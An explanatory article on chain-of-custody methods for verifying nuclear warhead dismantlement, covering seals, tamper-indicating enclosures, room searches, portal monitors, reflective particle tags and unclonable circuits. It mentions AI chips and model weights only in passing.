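# Chain of custody for nuclear warheads: tags, seals and monitoring through dismantlement, and their use for AI chips and model weights

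## Why a verified warhead must be tracked

In nuclear arms control, chain of custody is the unbroken evidence that a warhead stays the same object from the moment inspectors confirm it as genuine until technicians take it apart. Any treaty that required states to dismantle warheads would depend on such evidence, because a measurement holds only for one object at one moment. Suppose inspectors use a radiation detector on Monday and conclude that a container holds a warhead. On Tuesday, with the inspectors gone, the owner moves the warhead to a secret store, replaces it with a dummy containing some plutonium, and sends the dummy to dismantlement on Wednesday. Monday's reading was correct, but it can't show whether the dismantled object was the warhead.

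The remedies for this substitution problem are fairly simple: labels that are hard to copy, seals that show whether anyone lifted a lid, containers that show whether anyone drilled a hole, cameras, and radiation detectors at doors. A version of the same problem arises when someone checks an AI chip, or the file of learned numbers that makes up an AI model, and wants to rely on that check later.

In warhead monitoring, the host is the state whose warheads and facilities are inspected, and the inspector is the person or party checking the host's declarations. An accountable item is a warhead, component or container that the agreement obliges the host to account for. In a treaty between two nuclear powers, each state is both host and inspector. MacArthur, Hauck and Smith (2013) point out in *Confirmation of Nuclear Treaty Limited Items* that each state therefore has to judge every proposed technique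 both as the inspector using it and as the host subject to it.

### What the two sides want

According to *Nuclear Weapons* (Barth, 1999), a briefing for the US Congress, inspectors need enough confidence that the host dismantles a warhead and does not reuse its parts in new weapons. But the host needs to keep the design secret, so inspectors cannot watch the disassembly or take measurements that would reveal classified details. The official account of fifteen years of joint US–UK research, published by the US agency responsible for the warhead stockpile (NNSA, 2017), notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges states not to disclose information that could help others build a bomb. Even a host with nothing to hide therefore cannot give inspectors full access. Rhoades and DeLand (2011) write in *Warhead Monitoring*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, that the United States also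 classifies how many warheads are at a given site and when they move, which is more or less what a custody log would contain.

The usual compromise for measurements is an information barrier, made up of layers of hardware, software and procedure that let a detector take a full, secret reading but show inspectors only an agreed result, such as "plutonium mass above the threshold". MacArthur and colleagues acknowledge that a barrier that protects the host's secrets well also keeps from inspectors most of what they could use to test the declaration. Each measurement is therefore hard to negotiate and reveals little, and chain of custody lets inspectors keep using the result.

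### The basic vocabulary

Authentication means checking that an item is what the host declares, usually with a radiation measurement like the plutonium reading just described. Specialists also use the word for the inspectors' check that equipment works as agreed and that nobody has rigged it.

The next step is chain of custody, which the UK government's *UK arms control verification programme* defines as the techniques that give confidence that the items coming out of dismantlement originated from the object authenticated at the start. In a simple case, inspectors record a sealed container's number and seal at a missile base and check both again when the truck reaches the dismantlement plant. Rhoades and DeLand use a wider definition in the slides for their paper, in which the inspecting side accounts for a declared warhead continually from deployment to dismantlement, a period that includes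 years of the weapon's working life. In 2011 they complained that policymakers had not settled what the term meant, and that engineers were designing systems based on guesswork.

Continuity of knowledge is the corresponding idea in safeguards, the inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that civil nuclear material stays out of weapons. It means that inspectors can rely on an earlier measurement because nothing has changed since. If they measure a drum of plutonium, seal it, and find the seal and drum intact a year later, they can use last year's figure.

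A tag identifies one item. *Chain of Custody, Tags, Seals & Tamper-Indicating Enclosures*, from the nuclear-threat non-profit NTI, gives a serial number or bar code as the simplest kind. However, a host could print a duplicate bar code in minutes. A useful tag has to be hard to copy or move to another object.

A seal records whether someone opened a closure. A padlock delays a thief who lacks the key, but someone who has the key, or who cuts the padlock off and fits an identical one, may leave no sign of entry. A seal can be as weak as a loop of thin wire through the latch. NTI notes that it need not prevent access, only record "in some permanent and unambiguous manner" that access occurred. Somebody must therefore examine the seal for it to be of any use.

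A seal on the latch also does not show whether someone has breached the walls. The obvious attack is to leave the seal alone and drill through the side, as Smartt and Gastelum (2015) note in *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey*. A tamper-indicating enclosure is a container, housing or room that shows a breach anywhere on its surface. One example is a box of anodised aluminium, whose thin oxide skin looks different from the metal beneath, so a cut or drilled hole is visible.

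### From the missile to the component store

According to Rhoades and DeLand, American warheads are kept on submarines, in missile silos, at bomber bases, at air bases in Europe and in central military storage. Each warhead type has its own storage container or configuration. One Department of Energy site, the Pantex plant in Texas, handles both major maintenance and dismantlement. In the ideal scheme Barth describes, monitoring starts when a crew removes a warhead from its missile or from storage and seals it in a canister. Monitoring continues during transport and at the plant, then covers the components as they move to storage to await final disposal.

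Inside the plant, the warhead passes through a receiving area and an interim store before it reaches the disassembly area. Technicians there separate the fissile material (the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that sustains the nuclear explosion) from the conventional high explosive that sets it off. Researchers commonly define dismantlement as this separation. In the simplest model that NNSA describes, one container holding both materials goes in and two containers come out, one with fissile material but no explosive and the other with explosive but no fissile material. The fissile components then go into storage at the plant or leave for another site. Barth reported in 1999 that neither the United States nor Russia let foreign inspectors watch the disassembly, and that neither was likely to soon, so the chain of custody has to cover several distinct processes that inspectors cannot see.

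Warheads also move around a good deal before retirement. Rhoades and DeLand describe the replacement of a warhead on a land-based missile. Staff take a stored warhead out of its container, prepare it and drive it to the silo, and it then leaves the monitoring system. The warhead it replaces comes back to the base, but inspectors will probably not bring it under monitoring until their next visit, when they would have to authenticate it and tag its container. Such replacements would happen a few times a year. A life-extension programme disrupts custody far more, because every warhead of a type goes to Pantex, where workers take many apart to fit new components, and some may not re-enter monitoring for many months. The surveillance and flight-test programmes also remove a few warheads that never return.

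Rhoades and DeLand assumed a treaty covering every warhead a state owns, and most of these breaks come from weapons still in service. A treaty covering only retired warheads waiting for dismantlement would avoid most of these breaks but leave the rest of the stockpile untracked.

### A security problem in reverse

*Nuclear safeguards and security* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2005) argues that specialists have treated treaty monitoring too much as an extension of ordinary security, when it is a "backwards" version of the problem. The owners of a bank vault or a national nuclear store want to protect it from thieves. They choose the building, hire the guards and install the alarms, and they expect an intruder with limited numbers and means. In treaty monitoring, the possible cheat is the state that signed the treaty. It owns the warheads and the building, can call on national laboratories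 and a national budget, and keeps inspectors out much of the time.

Locks and guards lose most of their value under these conditions, because the host holds the keys and pays the guards. The inspectors' one advantage is that they can look for traces of tampering afterwards, so they rely heavily on seals and tags. Johnston's team, however, reported defeating every seal it had studied. It also notes that host staff may be the only people allowed to touch a warhead container, while the inspectors can only watch. A technician can then fail to close the seal fully, or secretly swap the inspectors' seal for another. The team found that few if any seals on the market were designed with a dishonest installer in mind.

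Monitoring equipment raises a similar difficulty. Before any equipment goes near a nuclear weapon, the host must certify that it is safe around explosives and will not leak secrets, so host engineers want to examine it closely. The inspectors want assurance that nobody has altered it, which is hardest to get after the host's engineers have handled it. NNSA's account of a 2011 US–UK exercise describes this conflict as inherent. Johnston and colleagues treat the host as a cheat throughout, which is the right assumption for testing a seal, but an honest host also wants good custody because it cannot otherwise prove that it kept its word.

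### Why inspectors cannot just check at the end

Following a warhead for years is expensive and intrusive. Stationing inspectors at the exit of the dismantlement plant to measure what comes out would be much simpler. The measurement is also easier there, because the explosive and casing no longer shield the fissile material.

A host that declares 100 warheads for dismantlement might also own 100 spare plutonium cores from earlier production. It could send the spare cores out through the exit and keep the warheads intact somewhere else. The inspectors would find 100 containers of weapons plutonium with no explosive in them, and every reading would be accurate. The readings would establish that these components exist, but could not connect them to the declared warheads. MacArthur and colleagues observe that some of the features that made the object a weapon, such as the arrangement of explosive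 around the fissile material, are gone by then.

More measurements at the exit do not close this gap. According to NNSA, a signal from the fissile-material container shows that some of the material is there, but not that all of it is. The lack of a signal from the other container is good evidence that it holds none, but not proof, because shielding can hide material. Showing directly that everything in the incoming warhead ended up in the outgoing container would be much stronger evidence, but the technology was not fully developed.

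Comparing radiation signatures before and after disassembly looks more promising. Barth reports that Department of Energy experts tested the idea on real American weapons in the late 1990s and could match components to a type of warhead. Matching the type doesn't establish which individual warhead the components came from. MacArthur and colleagues likewise say that comparing signatures can show that two items are "nominally identical", so a core from another warhead of the same design should also pass. The method also needs a reading from before dismantlement, so a check at the end is not enough, and something has to connect the two readings.

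How much custody before dismantlement matters depends on what the treaty promises. MacArthur and colleagues allow that if the parties care only about the act of dismantlement, a measurement afterwards has the strongest link to it and earlier custody matters less. A treaty under which declared warheads come off a list one by one needs that earlier custody. Measuring only when a warhead enters the system gives early assurance but then requires perfect custody for what may be years. A single measurement partway through is weaker still, because it needs robust custody both before and after it. MacArthur and colleagues would ideally measure at entry, just before dismantlement and after it, with the option of checks at other times. Repeated measurement also lets inspectors recover when custody fails, as it sometimes will.

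A warhead's origin can also help show that it is real. A warhead that inspectors saw come off an operational missile is more credible than one they first saw in a storage shed, because a state has little reason to arm its missiles with dummies. That evidence holds only if custody is continuous from the missile onward. In a study of what a robust regime would need, the UK's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) asked for such a stockpile history alongside authentication. It separately asked for assurance that the host adds no warheads beyond the agreed level, which seals on declared containers cannot provide.

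### What treaties have tracked

No US–Russian arms treaty has tracked warheads through dismantlement. The 1991 START treaty and its successors dealt mainly with missiles, launchers and bombers, which are large and comparatively easy to count. MacArthur and colleagues note that inspectors under the treaties then in force used radiation detectors only to confirm that an object was not a nuclear weapon, which is much easier than confirming that it is one. The strictness of verification has also varied between treaties. In *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo note that START had elaborate verification provisions, the 2002 Moscow treaty had none, and New START brought strict verification back in 2010.

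Barth recounts that the US Senate, when it approved START in 1992, instructed the executive branch to include warhead monitoring in any future strategic arms agreement. A US–Russian working group discussed the terms of a dismantlement regime in 1994 and 1995, until Russia broke off the talks, citing a need for internal review. The two countries' weapons laboratories continued to work together without a treaty.

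New START capped each side at 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, according to Good Authority's *Good to Know*, and also limited deployed warheads. The two sides verified compliance through inspections and data exchanges, and a joint commission handled disputes. Negotiators even agreed that inspectors could bring flashlights and two rolls of adhesive tape, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. Russia suspended its part in the verification in February 2023 but said it would keep to the limits, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*.

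New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe the central limits for one more year, but without verification (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). The United States let the deadline pass without responding and called for a new agreement (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, 2026). On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement laid out no steps toward limits on arsenals (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). As of December 2026, the United States was not negotiating with Russia or China (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026). According to the Federation of American Scientists, funding cuts at the State Department, NNSA's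 non-proliferation office and the intelligence community have also reduced the United States' capacity to carry out any follow-on agreement.

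## Following a warhead through rooms inspectors cannot enter

If a future treaty tracked warheads through dismantlement, its negotiators would have to decide what to seal, film or measure at every stage. *Boundary-Based Approach to Chain of Custody* (Krementz, Cunningham and colleagues) describes a method that a US–UK working group developed for making those decisions. At each stage, planners ask what is changing about the warhead, find a perimeter that still surrounds it, and choose measures to watch that perimeter.

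### From treaty text to seals on doors

The method has five steps:

1. Planners list what the custody system must do. Inspectors want to detect secret access or movement. The host wants to protect its secrets, safety rules and work schedule, and may ban some equipment from the building.
2. They identify every operation in which custody matters, ideally by watching someone perform it.
3. They classify each operation as static, transit or dynamic, according to what happens to the warhead.
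4. They find the boundaries around the warhead during that operation, such as a container, the walls of a room or a line watched by cameras.
5. They assign custody measures to each boundary.

Mistakes in the first two steps carry through to the rest. If planners never learn that technicians repack the warhead in a side room, they won't assign any measures to that room.

| Process | What changes | Suitable boundary | Typical measures |
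|---|---|---|---|
| Static, such as storage | Nothing | Fixed walls, fences and doors | Seals, locks, door alarms, guards, cameras |
| Transit, such as a truck journey | Location | A container or vehicle that moves with the warhead | Seals, locks, an inspector's line of sight |
| Dynamic, such as disassembly | The container, or the warhead itself | A line that people and parts may cross, often combined with walls | Cameras, radiation detectors at exits, measurements of what passes |

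Boundaries are usually nested. A stored warhead sits in a sealed container inside a locked bunker, so a broken seal on the container does not necessarily break the chain of custody if the bunker door stayed secure. During dismantlement the host has to open the container, which leaves the room as the innermost boundary.

The finished plan is a flowchart with symbols for each point where someone applies, checks or removes a measure. The working group tried the method on an imaginary "plant within a plant", a disassembly area that the host separates from the rest of its weapons work. Mapping the process and discussing equipment at the same time caused confusion, so the group learned to finish the map first. The flowchart does not include estimates of how well a seal or detector would perform. Krementz and colleagues present the method as one of several possible approaches.

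### Storage, transport and arrival

*Warhead Dismantlement Monitoring Options* describes procedures that a US Department of Energy study group developed for the Pantex plant in the late 1990s. Under one of its four options, inspectors track individual warheads to the door of the disassembly cell and track their components after they leave it, but do not watch the disassembly.

Under this option, a warhead arrives in a secure trailer on a date the host has declared in advance. Inspectors measure its radiation and may compare the result with a template, a stored reading from a genuine warhead of the same type. The host then puts the container in a storage bunker. This is a static process, so the container should come out unchanged. The sealed container is the inner boundary and the bunker is the outer one, and an inspectors' camera records activity between visits. The host also declares the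 container's bar code, seal number and position, along with the warhead's serial number, so inspectors can check any container against the declaration.

When the warhead's turn comes, inspectors check its seal and search the truck before loading, since a spare plutonium core could be hidden inside. Once the truck leaves, the sealed container replaces the bunker walls as the main boundary, and inspectors watch or escort the transfer. On arrival, they check the seal again but leave it in place.

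The truck delivers the warhead to a staging area outside the disassembly rooms, the last place where inspectors can examine it intact in its sealed container. They check the seal and may repeat the radiation measurement, although the study group doubted that the equipment would always fit there. The warhead may then pass through several bays for mechanical work before it reaches the cell where technicians remove the high explosive from the plutonium core, and inspectors would repeat their checks at each room.

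### Inside the disassembly cell

In the cell, technicians open the container and take the warhead apart. One item goes in, and several come out: the plutonium core, the explosive, often a sealed unit containing highly enriched uranium, and a good many non-nuclear parts. Tools and staff cross the boundary throughout. Inspectors can't see any of this, so they treat the room as an account that has to balance:

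$$M_{\text{before}} + M_{\text{in}} = M_{\text{out}} + M_{\text{after}}$$

Here the $M$ terms are the amounts of fissile material in the room beforehand, brought in, taken out and left afterwards. If the room had no fissile material at the start or the end, all the fissile material taken out must have come from the warhead that went in. The equation holds only if inspectors know about every route in and out. They never learn the actual quantities. Most of their instruments report only whether radiation exceeds a threshold, so "empty" means the room contained less fissile material than the detectors could find.

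#### Searching the room

Before the warhead enters, inspectors search the cell for nuclear material and undeclared openings. The most detailed public procedures come from NuDiVe, an exercise France and Germany ran at a research centre in Jülich in April 2022, using substitute radioactive sources. According to the *Supplement to the Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise*, inspectors compared the room with a building plan and had the hosts measure its dimensions. They then looked for vents, hatches, cupboards, shafts, drains and taps, and the hosts put an adhesive seal wherever the inspectors asked for one. This took far longer than necessary because nobody had told the inspectors how large the dismantled object would be, so they could not judge whether it would fit through something like an air hose.

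The hosts also operate the radiation detectors, while inspectors direct them and read the display. For the neutron search, a host first records the background in the corridor outside the room for five minutes, then carries the detector inside, still running, and takes a 30-second reading. The detector sets its alarm level from the background, so if the background were measured in the room, a host could make the detector less sensitive by hiding a neutron source there. Comparing the room with the corridor should expose such a source. If the corridor itself reads above 0.3 counts per second, the team takes two more readings elsewhere and uses the median.

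The host then moves the detector slowly along the surfaces of the room. The alarm sounds at two standard deviations above background, a fairly low threshold that makes missing a source less likely but causes more false alarms. A gamma search can run at the same time, with either a handheld detector or a gamma camera that takes an hour to form an image. The organisers set the handheld detector's dose-rate alarm at a level that should detect 50 grams of lightly shielded plutonium, far less than a weapon contains.

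#### Watching the exits

A portal monitor screens everyone entering or leaving the dismantlement room. In the exercise, it was two detector pillars in the corridor outside. Each person stands between the pillars for 20 seconds, and the alarm threshold is again 50 grams of lightly shielded weapon-grade plutonium. If the alarm keeps sounding, a colleague scans the person front and back with handheld detectors, including the soles of the shoes.

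For containers, the correct result depends on what the host has declared. The warhead's container must set off the alarm on the way in, and the container of separated nuclear material must set it off on the way out. If either fails to do so, the inspectors raise a dispute. All other containers must pass without an alarm, and the hosts then check them with handheld detectors as well. The portal's laptop could display secret measurements, so the hosts close it when weapon material is nearby, and inspectors see only a red light for gamma radiation or a blue one for neutrons. Before relying on those lights, inspectors watch a host test both pillars with small radioactive sources.

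After the disassembly, the containers of nuclear material are removed from the room because their radiation would hide any weaker source. Inspectors then search the room again. Without this second search, a host could leave the real core in the room and send out a spare.

#### How large to make the boundary

An ordinary disassembly room may have too many openings, or too many secrets visible, for this to work. US and UK specialists therefore built a monitored enclosure around the disassembly area during a 2011 exercise at Burghfield, a British weapons plant. *The 'Room within a Room' Concept for Monitored Warhead Dismantlement* (Tanner, Benz and colleagues, 2014) describes how the enclosure combined tamper-indicating panels, cameras, seals and portal monitors. It also blocked the inspectors' view of the work, which served the host's interest. The participants agreed that the approach was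 effective but that the individual technologies needed further development.

A host could instead draw one large boundary around a group of rooms. The Pantex study group considered fencing off four cells and a set of nearby bays, with inspection points for all traffic. Inspectors would then search the area only once, at the start, and would not follow warheads from room to room inside it. The group estimated a one-time cost of at least $12 million. It rejected a boundary around the entire disassembly zone because searching everyone who came and went could reveal information about weapons still in service. A large boundary also makes it harder to link a particular warhead to its parts. If ten similar warheads enter during a month and ten cores leave, the totals match, but inspectors may not be able to tell which core came from which warhead. That might be acceptable for a treaty that counts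 only totals.

### Matching the parts to the warhead

The portal alarm shows only that some fissile material is in the outgoing container. There is no mature way to measure directly whether all of it is there, so the usual suggestion is to look for fissile material everywhere else, which means checking the explosive's container, the room and everything that left the room. NNSA points out that "everywhere" is hard to define, let alone measure. If a direct method became available, NNSA suggests that two findings might be enough to demonstrate dismantlement: all the fissile material is in one container, and that container holds no explosive.

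Radiation signatures could reduce the need for inspectors to enter the plant. *Transparency in nuclear warhead dismantlement*, a 1996 conference paper from American weapons specialists, discusses using radiation measurements of the warhead to confirm its dismantlement without intrusive inspections inside. However, a spare core of the same design could pass the radiation check.

The NuDiVe exercise used signatures in a more limited way. Inspectors confirmed the intact warhead against an earlier template, then recorded a new template for the container of separated material. The new template would let them recognise that container later, but it didn't link the container to the original warhead. That link depended on the searches, the portal monitor and the unbroken watch on the room.

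#### How a host could defeat the accounting

To swap the core without detection, a host needs a substitute to send out and a way to keep the original. It could hide a spare core in a shielded cavity behind the cell wall before the first search. If that search misses the spare, technicians can exchange the two cores during disassembly and send out the spare, which sets off the portal alarm and matches any template for that design. The second search then misses the original because it is in the same shielded cavity. The material balances because the room held one hidden core during each search, though inspectors recorded none both times.

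An unmonitored hatch makes the swap easier. The spare comes in and the original leaves through the hatch, so inspectors correctly find the room empty in both searches. The search for openings therefore matters as much as the search for radiation, and inspectors check the seals on those openings afterwards.

The host could also try to carry both cores past the portal inside shielding. Enough shielding to hide a whole core from gamma and neutron detectors would be bulky, and cameras at the door could record the size and number of containers. Highly enriched uranium is harder to detect because it gives off much less radiation than plutonium. Active detectors, which fire neutrons at an object and measure the response, work better on shielded material, but NNSA reports that their radiation limits their approved use in American and British weapons plants.

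A host can also undermine the accounting by accident. After the simulated dismantlement in NuDiVe, the hosts proposed moving the unsealed container of nuclear material into an equipment room, because they believed the only laptop that could apply its electronic seal was there. An inspector agreed. Nobody had searched that room for radiation or sealed its openings. The inspection team later concluded that it could not rule out a hidden passage behind the wall where the container had stood, or material attached to the cart beneath it, and it declined to confirm that all the material was accounted for. The hosts maintained that no diversion could have occurred. They may well have been right, but without an earlier search of the room, the inspectors could not verify it.

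### Storing the components

Once the nuclear components leave the cell in containers, the Pantex procedures return to ordinary storage and transport measures. Inspectors measure and seal each container outside the cell. The plutonium cores go back to the storage bunkers, and the uranium units go to the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, where workers take them apart. Inspectors may also follow the non-nuclear parts to storage or disposal.

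In the bunker, the sealed container is again the inner boundary, and nothing should change between visits. Inspectors can watch a host system read the bar codes along an aisle, then choose containers at random for measurement. The warhead's old seal number no longer identifies its contents, because technicians opened its original container in the cell. Only the inspectors' log connects the old number with the new ones, so an error there could break the chain of custody even if every other step was done carefully.

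### Which equipment could support such a system

The flowchart doesn't show whether existing equipment could do the job. *Mapping and Evaluation of Technologies for Maintaining Chain of Custody* (Weeks, Poland and Krementz, 2016) describes a project that designed three custody systems for an imaginary warhead dismantlement. One could use only equipment approved for START and New START. Another could use anything ready for field use in fiscal year 2015, and the last could also use equipment that the team expected to be ready within five years.

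The treaty-approved case is a hard test because inspectors under those treaties used radiation detectors only to confirm that an object was not a weapon. Such measurements are close to what a room search requires, but they do not show that an object going in is a warhead or link it to the parts that come out.

Specialists from American weapons laboratories, the Pantex plant and Britain's AWE took part. They tried to make each system as good as its permitted equipment allowed, while weighing verification against cost, disruption to the plant and the host's need to certify every device. They assessed each design against criteria they had drawn up with other experts and used its weaknesses to improve the next one. NNSA's verification office used the remaining gaps to help decide which technologies to develop.

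## Tags that identify one item and resist copying

In any custody system, inspectors must repeatedly confirm that the container in front of them is the one they measured earlier. Under the Pantex procedures, they do this largely by reading a number off the container. For that reading to count as evidence, the tag has to be unique, hard to counterfeit and hard to transfer to another item. Even a tag that can't be copied is useless if someone can peel it off in one piece and attach it to another container. Hill, Dreasei and McCann (1994), in *Tagging RDT&E*, a report on tags for the START treaty, ask for all these properties and also want the tag to show tampering.

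### Serial numbers, bar codes and radio tags

Bar codes and serial numbers are easy to forge. They work in a warehouse, where the usual problems are lost boxes and typing errors and nobody gains much by forging a label, but a country under treaty inspection might use a forged label to hide a warhead. Ordinary radio tags, which transmit a stored number when a reader powers them, are also easy to forge because someone can record the number and write it to another chip.

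Cryptography makes a radio tag harder to copy, but the chip still has to stay on the right object. Hill and colleagues surveyed commercial electronic identification chips and found them cheap and flexible, but most would have needed changes to their data security and to the way they attached to the item. The team thought plain serial numbers could be used to track the destruction of conventional weapons in Europe, but preferred proper tags for combat aircraft and attack helicopters.

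A printed label can also serve as a security tag if inspectors examine it closely enough. One laboratory system photographed labels through a microscope and identified each one by the fine structure of its surface. The inspector had to compare the photographs by eye, and Hill and colleagues recommended an objective method because the differences could be very subtle.

### Reflective particle tags

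The best-documented warhead tag, the reflective particle tag, is essentially glitter in clear glue. Sandia National Laboratories developed it for arms control, and American officials were demonstrating it to the Soviet delegation by 1989, during the START negotiations.

To apply a reflective particle tag, an inspector lightly roughens the surface, wipes it with alcohol and daubs on a mixture of clear resin and hematite, a shiny iron ore ground into flakes about 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres across. *Automated Reflective Particle Tag System for Physical Authentication* (Merkle, Horak and colleagues, 2010) gives the original recipe as 72% hematite by weight. An ultraviolet lamp hardens the resin within a few minutes, fixing the flakes in a random arrangement of positions and angles that even the inspector could not reproduce.

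The inspector then takes reference images with a reader that locks onto a frame around the tag. The reader's camera photographs the tag under one lamp at a time, each shining from a different direction. According to Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues (2014), in *Non-Contact Handheld Reader for Reflective Particle Tags*, a flake shows up only if it lies within about one degree of the angle that reflects the lamp into the camera. Each lamp therefore produces a different pattern of bright dots. A printed photograph of the tag would fail this test because its dots would stay the same whichever lamp was on. The version that Hill and colleagues tested used 20 light angles, and later readers used four or fewer.

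On a later visit, the inspector reads an identifying code, which retrieves the reference images, and fits the reader back in the same position. Software then compares the new image under each lamp with the old one. Gonzales, Wang and colleagues (2009), in *Reflective Particle Tag for Arms Control and Safeguards Authentication*, describe one such program:

1. It finds distinctive patches in both images, more than 12,000 in one example.
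2. It converts each patch into a list of 128 numbers that stays nearly the same if the picture is rotated, resized or brighter.
3. It pairs each patch with the most similar one in the other image.
4. It looks for a single shift, rotation and change of scale that carries the old patches onto their partners to within one pixel. The share of patches that agree is the match percentage.
5. It rejects the result if the images differ by 100 pixels or more of shift, 2% of scale or two degrees of rotation, because a properly fitted reader should not move that much.

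Gonzales and colleagues tried the program on images of 244 tags. On average, 45% of the patches agreed in the 1,005 comparisons that should have matched, and 0.02% agreed in the 1,192,297 that should not have. The lowest score for a genuine match was 3.28% and the highest for a false one was 0.46%, so any threshold between those scores would have separated the two groups. The low genuine scores all came from badly focused photographs. Once the program also checked the shift, scale and rotation, no false match passed.

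These results are very good, but the million-odd comparisons are far from independent, because 244 tags make only about 30,000 different pairs. The team also found that moving the lamp by 90 degrees made two images of the same tag differ as much as images of two different tags, which is why extra lamps add so much security. The main weakness is that the program might accept a tag when only a small part of it has changed, for example if someone cut a slot through it and repaired it. Gonzales and colleagues planned to align the two images and subtract one from the other to expose such changes.

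Merkle and colleagues tested whether an operator could reliably repeat a reading. They removed and repositioned the reader in each of 1,543 trials on three tags. The system failed in 14% of trials, and nearly three-quarters of those failures came from software misreading the printed serial number, not the glitter. It correctly recognised the tag in all the other trials. Merkle and colleagues still needed a way to tell a harmless scratch or dent on the tag from a cut made by someone tampering with it.

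They also pulled samples of a newer epoxy mixture off various materials to test its strength. The mixture usually broke before it came off the surface, which is what inspectors would want. On painted steel at −50 °C, however, the paint came off first. A host that could chill a painted container might be able to remove the tag intact, with the paint still attached, and transfer it to another item, so inspectors should probably put such tags on bare metal.

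Some hosts will not let inspectors touch an item with a reader, so Smartt and colleagues built a handheld reader that works from about 10 centimetres away. On two tags, comparisons between readings of the same tag scored between 8% and 36%, while comparisons between different tags scored almost zero. The team set its acceptance threshold at 5%, which it calls arbitrary. It also acknowledges that no formula gives an absolute value for the tag's security, which depends partly on how hard the tag is for an adversary to copy.

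### Using marks that are already there

If the host does not want glue on a container, inspectors can use random features of the container itself, called intrinsic tags. DeVolpi, of Argonne National Laboratory, describes two ways to record the fine texture of a surface, joint or weld. An electron microscope can map the texture in three dimensions at a scale of thousandths of a millimetre, or an inspector can press plastic against it to take a cast, which is cheap and simple. Moving such a tag to another container would mean moving that piece of the container, though the tag identifies only the container, not its contents.

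Features below the surface can also identify an item. In the 1990s, one American laboratory developed an ultrasonic reader that sent sound pulses into missile casings made of fibre and resin and recorded the echoes from their irregular internal structure. In the tests that Hill and colleagues describe, the reader was very unlikely to accept the wrong object, but it rejected the right one more often than they wanted. Small errors in positioning the scanner changed the result, particularly on fibreglass, and nobody knew how the echoes would change with age or weather. The laboratory recommended shelving the system. A related method, which identifies an object by the frequencies at which it naturally vibrates, also needed more repeatable readings.

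An eddy-current probe uses a coil to induce small electric currents in metal, and cracks and uneven welds disturb those currents. In *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions*, DeLand, Glaser and colleagues (2017) suggest using such a probe to identify an equipment box uniquely by its welds. They propose this only as an option and report no error rates.

False rejections are more serious here than in most identification systems, such as door scanners, where a rejected employee can try again. If a tag reader rejects a genuine container, the inspectors have apparent evidence that a nuclear power has swapped a warhead.

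### Physical unclonable functions

A physical unclonable function is a device whose random manufacturing variations identify it and, in principle, cannot be reproduced. The reflective tag fits this description, but engineers usually use the term for an electronic circuit. Forden (2019), in *Arms Control Opportunities for Inherently Safe and Secure Nuclear Command, Control*, gives the example of a common type of memory chip. When the power comes on, each memory cell settles at 0 or 1, depending on tiny differences between its transistors. Each chip produces nearly the same pattern every time, but nobody can predict the pattern of one chip from that of another. Engineers can build seals on the same principle or use it to identify AI chips.

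Other circuits work by challenge and response. Before installing the circuit, inspectors send it many input signals and record the responses. Later, they send one of those inputs again and check whether the response matches the recorded one. Forden proposes putting such a circuit in every warhead during assembly. The inspectors, but not the warhead's owner, would have the list of inputs and responses. Inspectors could then check many warheads quickly, including some mounted on missiles, without taking each one to a central site for a radiation measurement.

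Forden notes that someone with unlimited access to an "unclonable" circuit could collect enough of its responses to build a device that imitates it. His design would therefore stop working after a fixed number of queries, and the warhead would have to go back to the plant for a new circuit. More research is also needed on whether the circuits would stay stable over a warhead's lifetime. A circuit moved into a dummy warhead would still give the right responses, so it would have to be integrated with the real warhead tightly enough that removing it would leave evidence. This would require the owner to redesign part of its weapon for the sake of inspectors.

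### How close a match is close enough

No two readings of the same tag agree perfectly, so inspectors have to decide how many differences to tolerate. Suppose a reader turns each tag into $m$ bits, every bit is independent, and two unrelated tags agree on any given bit half the time. If inspectors accept up to $t$ mismatches, the chance that an unrelated tag passes is:

$$P(\text{false match}) = \sum_{k=0}^{t} \binom{m}{k} \frac{1}{2^m}$$

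The binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose which $k$ bits disagree, and each combination has a probability of $1/2^m$. With 100 bits and a tolerance of 25 mismatches, the sum is about 3 in 10 million. Hill and colleagues designed their tag reader with thresholds meant to keep each kind of error below one in a million.

Wear makes the genuine tag look less like its reference. If dirt, scratches and reading noise flip each bit independently with probability $p$, the chance of wrongly rejecting it is:

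$$P(\text{false rejection}) = \sum_{k=t+1}^{m} \binom{m}{k} p^k (1-p)^{m-k}$$

For 100 bits, this gives:

| Chance that wear flips a bit | False rejections, tolerance of 25 | False rejections, tolerance of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 in a million | 6 in a billion |
| 15% | 0.3% | 4 in 100,000 |
| 20% | 9% | 0.6% |
| 25% | 45% | 10% |

A tag that works almost perfectly at 10% wear causes frequent false alarms at 20%. Inspectors could raise the tolerance to 30 bits, but the chance of a false match would rise to about 4 in 100,000, roughly 140 times higher. More bits would reduce both false alarms and false matches, provided the bits are independent. Neighbouring parts of an image often vary together, so 100 recorded bits may contain only as much information as 50 independent ones. With 50 independent bits and a tolerance of 12, the chance of a false match is about 1.5 in 10,000.

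All these false-match figures give the chance that a tag made at random happens to resemble the reference, but a forger does not make tags at random. A copy that gets each bit right 85% of the time would pass the 25-mismatch test 99.7% of the time, as often as a genuine tag with 15% wear. Any tolerance that inspectors add for wear therefore also helps the forger. If the host moves the original tag to a dummy, the reading may still match perfectly. Finding out how hard tags are to copy or remove requires people to try it.

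### The Buddy Tag

Many of these methods still require the host to put something on a warhead or its container, or to let inspectors get very close to it. Hosts worry that this could be unsafe or reveal where their warheads go. The Buddy Tag, which Sandia first proposed around 1990, sits near the warhead instead of being attached to it.

Tagging suits a treaty that limits the total number of warheads. Each state receives one tag for every warhead it declares, and an inspector who finds more warheads than tags at a site has evidence of a violation. *Princeton's "Dinky" train helps nuclear arms control researchers* (Princeton University, 2020) compares this to car licence plates. The police do not need to gather every car in one place to count them, because any car without a plate is suspicious.

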